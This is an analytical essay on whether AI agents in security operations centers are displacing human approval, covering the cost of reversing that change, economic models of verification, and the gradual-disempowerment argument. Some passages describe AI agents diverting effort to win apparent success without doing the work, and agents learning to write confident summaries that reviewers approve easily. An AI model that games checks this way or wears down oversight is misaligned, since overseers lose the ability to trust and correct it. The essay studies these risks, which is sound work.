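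Vectra reports that 72% of the AI users in Prophet Security's survey had tried to build their own AI tool, and that 46% of those had dropped it, replaced it with a commercial one or never put it into production. But a SOC that swaps its own agent for a vendor's hasn't necessarily brought back human review.

The lack of documented cases of companies restoring approval steps is weak evidence that agents make few mistakes. Companies rarely publicize their errors, and restoring an approval step would usually be an unannounced change to a setting. They also have to notice a mistake before they can respond to it, and people are much less likely to notice that an agent dismissed a real attack than that it locked an account. Human review of alerts that agents judge harmless is therefore the least likely to be restored, although it is also the easiest to justify removing.

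### Why the change is hard to undo

Autonomy is mostly easy to reverse in the software itself. SentinelOne says an administrator can deactivate its investigations at any time, and Microsoft's agent has a pause button. A customer who removes Microsoft's agent loses all the feedback analysts have given it, which is a reason to pause it instead. The larger obstacles are in staffing and contracts, though this is an inference from documents that show how companies sell and plan for autonomy.

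Suppose a SOC lets its agent close a share s of its cases and staffs for the rest. If it later returns every case to people, their caseload is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s). At Elastic's 12%, the caseload would rise by about 14%, which a team could probably absorb. At Sophos's 52%, it would roughly double, and at UnderDefense's 95%, it would be 20 times as large. The automatically closed cases are probably quicker than the rest, so the hours would rise by less. Even so, a provider at 95% could not restore full review within any reasonable time, because it would first have to hire and train most of a new workforce.

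Vendors encourage customers to plan around the analyst time that agents save. In MSSP Alert's *SentinelOne brings Purple AI agentic investigation Into the SOC*, Chris Corde, SentinelOne's chief product officer, said that each investigation the agent resolves saves a provider 20 to 30 minutes of analyst time, and promised "more endpoints per headcount." CrowdStrike sells a consulting service that redesigns triage and containment around a customer's staffing model. If a SOC uses the saved hours to take on more customers instead of improving its reviews, it loses the analyst time it would need to keep or restore human approval.

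Service prices can also make the change hard to reverse. Corde suggested that providers sell autonomous investigation as a separate tier of service and charge extra for analysts' response. At $60 an hour, the 20 to 30 minutes of analyst time saved are worth $20 to $30 per investigation. A provider that has passed this saving on to its customers would have to raise prices or accept a loss to restore human investigation. Blackpoint includes its agent in every tier of its identity service at no extra charge, so cautious customers cannot choose a cheaper version without it. Customers who bought containment in under two minutes may also object to waiting for an analyst.

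The loss of junior posts would take longest to reverse. Kohgadai (2025) predicts in *The Human-AI SOC* that the Tier 1 role will largely disappear within two to three years, and that junior analysts will review the agent's investigations instead of doing their own. Kohgadai expects them to learn faster because they will read complete investigations instead of spending the day collecting data. They may, but nobody has tested this on analysts who started their careers with an agent. In Microsoft's trial, professionals who saw the agent's verdict of "harmless" missed far more attacks than those who worked without it. A SOC whose junior staff have only reviewed an agent's work may therefore have nobody ready to take over when it needs to switch the agent off.

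Some organizations may have to stop using AI investigations even if they want to keep them. Under one version of Google Cloud's *Google Agentic SOC Trial details*, customers on the lower subscription tier would keep their old results when the trial ended but could not run new investigations. SentinelOne limits how many investigations start automatically each day. Once a customer reaches the limit, automatic investigations pause until the next day unless the customer asks for more. Vendors can also fail. Vectra cites an industry analyst who counted 123 sellers of AI for SOCs in 2026 and expects about 20 comprehensive ones to remain independent by 2030. If a vendor closed, its customers would immediately have to handle the whole alert queue again with only the staff they had kept.

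## Whether competition wears down oversight

A monitoring provider that brought back human investigation would have to raise its prices while its competitors kept theirs low. Some writers on AI risk see the same pressure across the whole economy. They argue that competition will erode oversight, as organizations that keep human supervision of AI lose ground to those that drop it, until little supervision is left.

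Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small, steady improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and governments without a sudden takeover. As part of this argument, they say that a company insisting on strict human oversight is at a disadvantage against one that does not, and that companies relying on AI have less reason to invest in human skills.

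Hendrycks (2023) makes an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three conditions. In a story that he labels speculative, people check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency," and companies that keep the checks lose out to those that remove them.

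In Hendrycks's story, companies loosen oversight because of competition and a clean record. The clean record could persuade even a company with no competitors to do so.

A clean record is weak evidence that an AI security agent catches attacks, because attack alerts can be rare. The median organization in Prophet Security's survey gets 100 alerts a day. If 0.01% of them belong to an attack, as in the large security operations center that Yang and colleagues studied, it gets one attack alert every 100 days. The worst agent in Tsegai and colleagues' test, which missed 70.2% of attack alerts, would then miss one about every 142 days. Even if reviewers caught every miss, they would have a 43% chance of finding none in four months.

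*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Hendrycks offered a string of verbal arguments where a formal model would be more useful. Economists have since modeled closely related questions, and their results don't all agree.

### Checking that cannot keep up

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of checking the result. More computing power makes the agent cheaper. Checking depends on experienced people, whose number grows slowly. In the paper's notation, somewhat simplified, the cost of checking a task is:

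Cost to check = w × t ÷ S

Here w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time until it is clear whether the decision was right, and S is the reviewer's experience. A company can safely hand a task to an agent if the agent costs less than a person and the cost to check is below B, the most the company will spend on checking. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone."

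In a SOC, the time t it takes to discover a mistake is short for a wrong isolation but can be months for a wrongly closed alert. Under the formula, containment is therefore easy to check, while a verdict that an alert is harmless is hard to check. Staged attacks avoid this problem because the SOC knows the right answer in advance.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that the share of agents' work that gets checked will fall. A team that can check 100 cases a day covers 10% of 1,000 cases but only 1% of 10,000. However, more computing power does not by itself make any particular task harder to check. In their formal model, the checked share falls if the newly automated tasks are harder to check than the old ones, or if reviewers lose experience. The volume of work in a SOC depends mainly on alerts and attacks, which don't increase just because agents become cheaper to run.

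The loss of experience comes from what Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop." People gain experience by doing routine work or practicing, and they lose some of it every year. Over time, experience settles at:

S = (time on routine work + time on practice) ÷ yearly rate of loss

Suppose analysts spend 40% of their time on routine cases, do no separate practice and lose 40% of their experience a year. S settles at 1. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs half an hour to find the truth when S is 1, a check costs $30, which is within a budget of $40. If agents then handle half of the routine cases, S falls toward 0.5 and the cost of a check rises toward $60, exceeding the budget after about 21 months. Spending the freed 20% of analysts' time on simulated cases would have kept S at 1.

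These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the damage is easy to miss. A manager automates some routine work, and nearly two years later the checks cost more than the company will pay, though nobody decided to give up checking.

This result assumes that the wage stays fixed as experience changes. Catalini and colleagues also consider the case where pay rises faster than experience. The result then reverses, and the most experienced reviewers cost the most per check. Some checks become unaffordable in both cases, but training more experts solves the problem only if their pay doesn't rise faster than their experience.

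How much a company will spend on checking depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. Suppose a check costs $10 and prevents $30 of expected harm, but the company would pay for only 20% of that harm. The check saves the company only $6, so the company drops it, even though it prevents harm worth three times its cost. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend stricter liability and mandatory insurance. They also warn against having AI check AI, since two similar systems may miss the same problems. The improved system that Tsegai and colleagues built is some evidence that AI checking can work anyway.

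### Owners who already pay for enough checking

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, shows that companies left to themselves do not always buy too little verification. In the paper's model, AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that earns them apparent success, such as passing a test without solving the problem. As agents divert more capacity, a loss that hits every company at once becomes more likely. Owners can pay for verification that makes apparent success harder to earn.

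A company that verifies more gets more useful work from its agents. But when all companies verify more, they all want more employees to work alongside the agents, which raises wages, so each company earns less from verification than it expected. Without a risk of shared loss, companies would buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. With a shared risk, verification also makes everyone safer, and this benefit may be larger or smaller than the wage effect.

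Pinter finds a clearer gain when all companies shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Useful output hardly changes, because better control makes up for the lost capacity. Agents also divert less, and the shared loss becomes less likely. One company acting alone would barely change the shared risk, so the shift has to be coordinated.

Shared losses are a real possibility in security because thousands of customers run the same software. Pinter cites a study of how a CrowdStrike outage disrupted patient care. If one vendor's agent made the same mistake for all its customers, they could all lose computers or miss an attack at the same time.

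Pinter's result supports spending on verification in general, which could mean staged attacks or better tests instead of human approval. The size of the gain is also unknown. Pinter asked four language models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates of the chance of a shared loss over a year ranged from 0.1% to 1.3%. Those are guesses, and some of the models' worse scenarios implied far higher risks.

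### Two providers and one approval step

Neither model follows two competitors reacting to each other, which is the core of the erosion claim. A small game with made-up numbers does.

Two monitoring providers, A and B, each earn 10 if both keep human approval. Removing it saves a provider 3. If only one removes it, that provider also wins customers worth 4 from the other by responding faster. If both remove it, neither wins customers from the other, and they compete on price until customers get the whole saving of 3. L is a provider's own expected loss from its agent's mistakes, such as compensation and canceled contracts.

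| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 17 − L |
| A removes approval | A earns 17 − L, B earns 6 | Each earns 10 − L |

If B keeps approval, A earns 10 by keeping it too and 17 − L by removing it, so A removes it when L is below 7. If B has already removed it, A earns 6 by keeping it and 10 − L by following, so A follows only when L is below 4. B's choices are the same, which gives three outcomes:

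- When L is below 4, both remove approval, and each earns less than the 10 it started with.
- When L is between 4 and 7, one removes it and the other does better by staying as it is.
- When L is above 7, neither removes it.

Competition can therefore reduce human approval without eliminating it. In the middle range, a cautious provider survives with fewer customers, and anyone who wants human approval can still buy it.

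The providers' losses don't necessarily make society worse off, because customers gain the price cut. Whether it is worse off depends on H, the uncompensated harm to customers or other people from each provider that removes approval. The total gain is 3 − L − H if one provider removes approval and 2 × (3 − L − H) if both do.

| Provider's own loss (L) | Uncompensated harm (H) | What the providers do | Total gain or loss |
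|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both remove approval | +2 |
| 1 | 5 | Both remove approval | −6 |
| 3.5 | 0 | Both remove approval | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | One removes approval | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | Neither removes approval | 0 |

The providers behave identically whether H is 1 or 5, so an outsider who sees both drop approval can't tell from this whether it was a good idea. When mistakes cost 6 per provider and each provider pays only 1 of that, the total loss is 6. Making providers pay the full 6 by law would help, but one would still remove approval, because the customers it wins are worth more to it than the remaining cost.

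The game also assumes that customers reward a provider for removing approval. Some may penalize it instead, since companies such as Huntress advertise their human analysts. If removing approval lost a provider customers worth 2, a provider that removed it alone would earn 11 − L, and would do so only if L were below 1. Whether competition erodes oversight therefore depends on what customers notice and want, as well as on costs.

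L is high for needless isolations, because customers notice them at once. For missed attacks, L is low and H can be high, because even a customer who discovers the attack may be unable to show that the provider's agent closed the alert. The game therefore suggests that providers will stop checking alerts the agent has marked harmless well before they stop requiring human approval for disruptive actions.

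### Oversight can weaken without a rival

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single worker, with no rival companies, who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI unchecked, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker has accurate beliefs about the AI and weighs success against effort, delegating everything if delegation is worthwhile and nothing otherwise. A tiny difference in ability can therefore change how someone does all of their work.

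In the paper's illustrative example, the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker 75%. Suppose doing a task by hand takes 1.2 units of effort in the model. A worker whose checking skill is just below a certain level does everything by hand. A worker just above that level delegates everything and catches about a quarter of the AI's mistakes, and the success rate falls from 75% to about 72%. The second worker is slightly better off because delegating saves effort. The employer is worse off with the second worker, despite the better checking, because it loses more than the worker does when a task fails.

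An analyst paid by the number of cases closed also has to choose between speed and careful review. If approvals in a SOC become careless, the cause may be how the SOC rewards its analysts, and a company with no competitors would have the same problem if it rewarded them the same way.

Supervising AI agents can also make people worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practice and the less ready they are when it fails. Someone who approves an agent's requests all day loses track of what the agent is doing and gets worse at judging it. If developers then count approvals as successes when training the next version, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

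Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and report no experiment of their own. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work, including essay writing and programming, and some is people's accounts of their own fading attention. The general pattern fits Dissanayake and colleagues' observation that participants became less careful when the agent had just been right.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. Their answer to the objection that better AI will make oversight unnecessary is less convincing. They say perfect agents are unrealistic, but an approval step can stop being worthwhile long before an agent is perfect. If an agent is disconnecting laptops that someone can reconnect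 in minutes, an error rate of a few percent may be low enough to do without approval.

Fading skill also distorts the cost comparison. In the earlier example of the order-processing server, approval was worth its cost if the reviewer caught at least 40% of the agent's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer starts at 70% and slips to 30% after a year of approving requests that were nearly all correct. A manager who measures the catch rate only at the end of that year will find that the approval step wastes money and will drop it. The calculation is correct, but a single late measurement can't show that the step was once worthwhile and failed because nobody maintained the reviewer's skill.

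Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to prevent the decay, including planted mistakes, regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and breaks. They admit that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into performance scores.

### Where the checking goes

Removing an approval step does not always remove the work. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that checking moves elsewhere when people stop supervising each step. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the agent may touch, the software has to keep records and let a person interrupt it, and afterwards somebody has to confirm the result, repair mistakes and handle complaints.

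If a company's agent isolates 200 laptops a year and is wrong 20% of the time, approving every isolation at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. A reviewer who catches 70% of the mistakes lets 12 through, and without a reviewer all 40 go ahead. If the help desk needs half an hour to sort out each one, the extra 28 mistakes take 14 hours to fix. The SOC reports saving 17 hours, but 14 hours of new work go to the help desk, which probably had no say in the decision. Neither figure includes the time lost by employees who could not work.

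Moving human review from individual requests to rules set in advance can still improve oversight. A senior analyst who spends a day listing the servers that an agent must never isolate may prevent more harm than a tired colleague approving requests at 3 a.m. Shi and DiFranzo themselves warn that constant approval requests lead to superficial consent, and they want human attention before actions that are hard to reverse or affect other people.

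They also looked for the replacement checks in 63 public documents about AI agents, most of them research papers. The tools an agent could use were clear in 40 documents. Records of its activity were clear in 37, though such records are of little use to a SOC if nobody reads them. Points where a person or a rule could stop the agent were clear in only six, independent checks of the result in four, ways to recover from a mistake in two, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in one. The sample was not representative, and developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

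### Erosion or efficiency

Security companies are removing some human checks. They may be giving up checks worth keeping because competitors or budgets leave them little choice, or they may be dropping checks that were never worth much.

The efficiency reading has a lot in its favor. At the costs assumed earlier, reviewing every verdict that an alert was harmless saved barely more than it cost, and waiting for approval before isolating a laptop did more harm than good when the attacker was fast. Both readings predict the order in which products have dropped human checks, so that order doesn't show which reading is right. Checks on harmless verdicts take the most time for each mistake they catch, and customers are least likely to notice their loss.

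Other evidence could separate them:

| Evidence | If companies are dropping checks of little value | If pressure is wearing useful checks down |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | The company measures them before and after the change | It measures speed and savings only |
| Freed time | Some goes to sampling closed cases, staged attacks or threat hunting | It goes to more customers or fewer staff |
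| Response to failures | Human review returns where the agent did badly | Review stays off because nobody is left to do it |
| Timing | The change follows better results from the agent | It follows a competitor's launch or a budget cut |

Most organizations fail the test on missed attacks, since only a quarter of the teams in the SANS survey track recall. Elastic comes closest to passing because it measured its agents' accuracy before it removed any review, although accuracy mostly reflects how the agents handle harmless alerts. A company that doesn't measure missed attacks can't know whether it is right to drop a check.

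The evidence is mixed on how security operations centers (SOCs) use the time that agents save. Sophos says its analysts have moved to threat hunting and advising customers, and Prophet Security's respondents also planned to do more hunting. This is some evidence of efficiency rather than weaker oversight, because hunters look for attacks that the agent may have missed. But the European provider that Dropzone AI describes used the time to take on more customers. It would help to know how many hours a SOC spends looking for its agent's mistakes per 1,000 cases the agent closes. That number should fall when a SOC replaces full review with a good sample, but a fall to zero would mean the SOC has stopped looking for mistakes.

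Since companies would rarely announce that they had restored approval, a better test is what they commit to in advance. A SOC might decide that if a monthly sample turns up two missed attacks of the same kind, people will review every alert of that kind until the agent improves. It would also have to keep enough analysts to do so. A SOC with no such commitment and no spare analysts has made its removal of approval permanent, however badly the agent performs.

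Timing is the only one of these tests that directly concerns competition. The others show whether a company was careful, and a company can be careless because of a hiring freeze, a persuasive salesperson or habit. A monitoring provider might lose customers by keeping an approval step, but keeping one in an in-house SOC does not lose a bank customers to other banks. If in-house teams and providers with similar agents and workloads gave up approval at the same rate, competition between providers would probably not be the main cause. None of the surveys reports approval separately for the two groups, although a survey company could easily collect this.

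So far, the evidence of competitive pressure comes mostly from vendors' promises, such as those from SentinelOne and Blackpoint that providers can grow without a matching rise in staff. These promises appeal to a provider's wish to grow at lower cost than its rivals, which is the pressure in the game. The claim that competition erodes oversight depends on providers losing customers because they kept human approval, and the promises don't show that any did.

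### What one industry can show

Competition is likely to erode oversight in security operations because the volume of work is very large, the worst mistakes go unnoticed, and customers can hardly judge the quality of what they buy. Removing approval is also more reasonable there than elsewhere, because attackers move quickly and a person can reverse many containment actions within minutes. Hospitals and courts can reverse few of their actions this way, and their professionals may be personally answerable for decisions. If SOCs gave up approval, that would therefore be weak evidence about whether hospitals will.

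Unlike most industries, security also has to compete with attackers. A SOC that waits for approval can fall behind an intruder even if no other company is involved, and vendors appeal to that fear at least as often as to cost. A provider that removes approval may be responding to attackers, rivals or both, and its announcement alone wouldn't show which.

The security industry is a better test of whether the erosion of oversight is inevitable than of how common it is. If companies with too few analysts, heavy workloads and enthusiastic vendors still keep people in charge of disruptive actions, then such pressure does not automatically remove human control. Prophet Security's survey suggests this is true for now, since most respondents left all actions to people. The opposite result would show that oversight can erode, but not how often, because the security industry is an obvious place to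 look for erosion.

Kulveit and colleagues' claim goes much further than any of this, since it requires many separate losses of control, in companies, governments and culture, to add up to one that people cannot reverse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Letting an agent isolate laptops overnight is a small step by comparison, and a SOC's managers can still change the setting back in the morning if they have kept enough people who know how to do the work.
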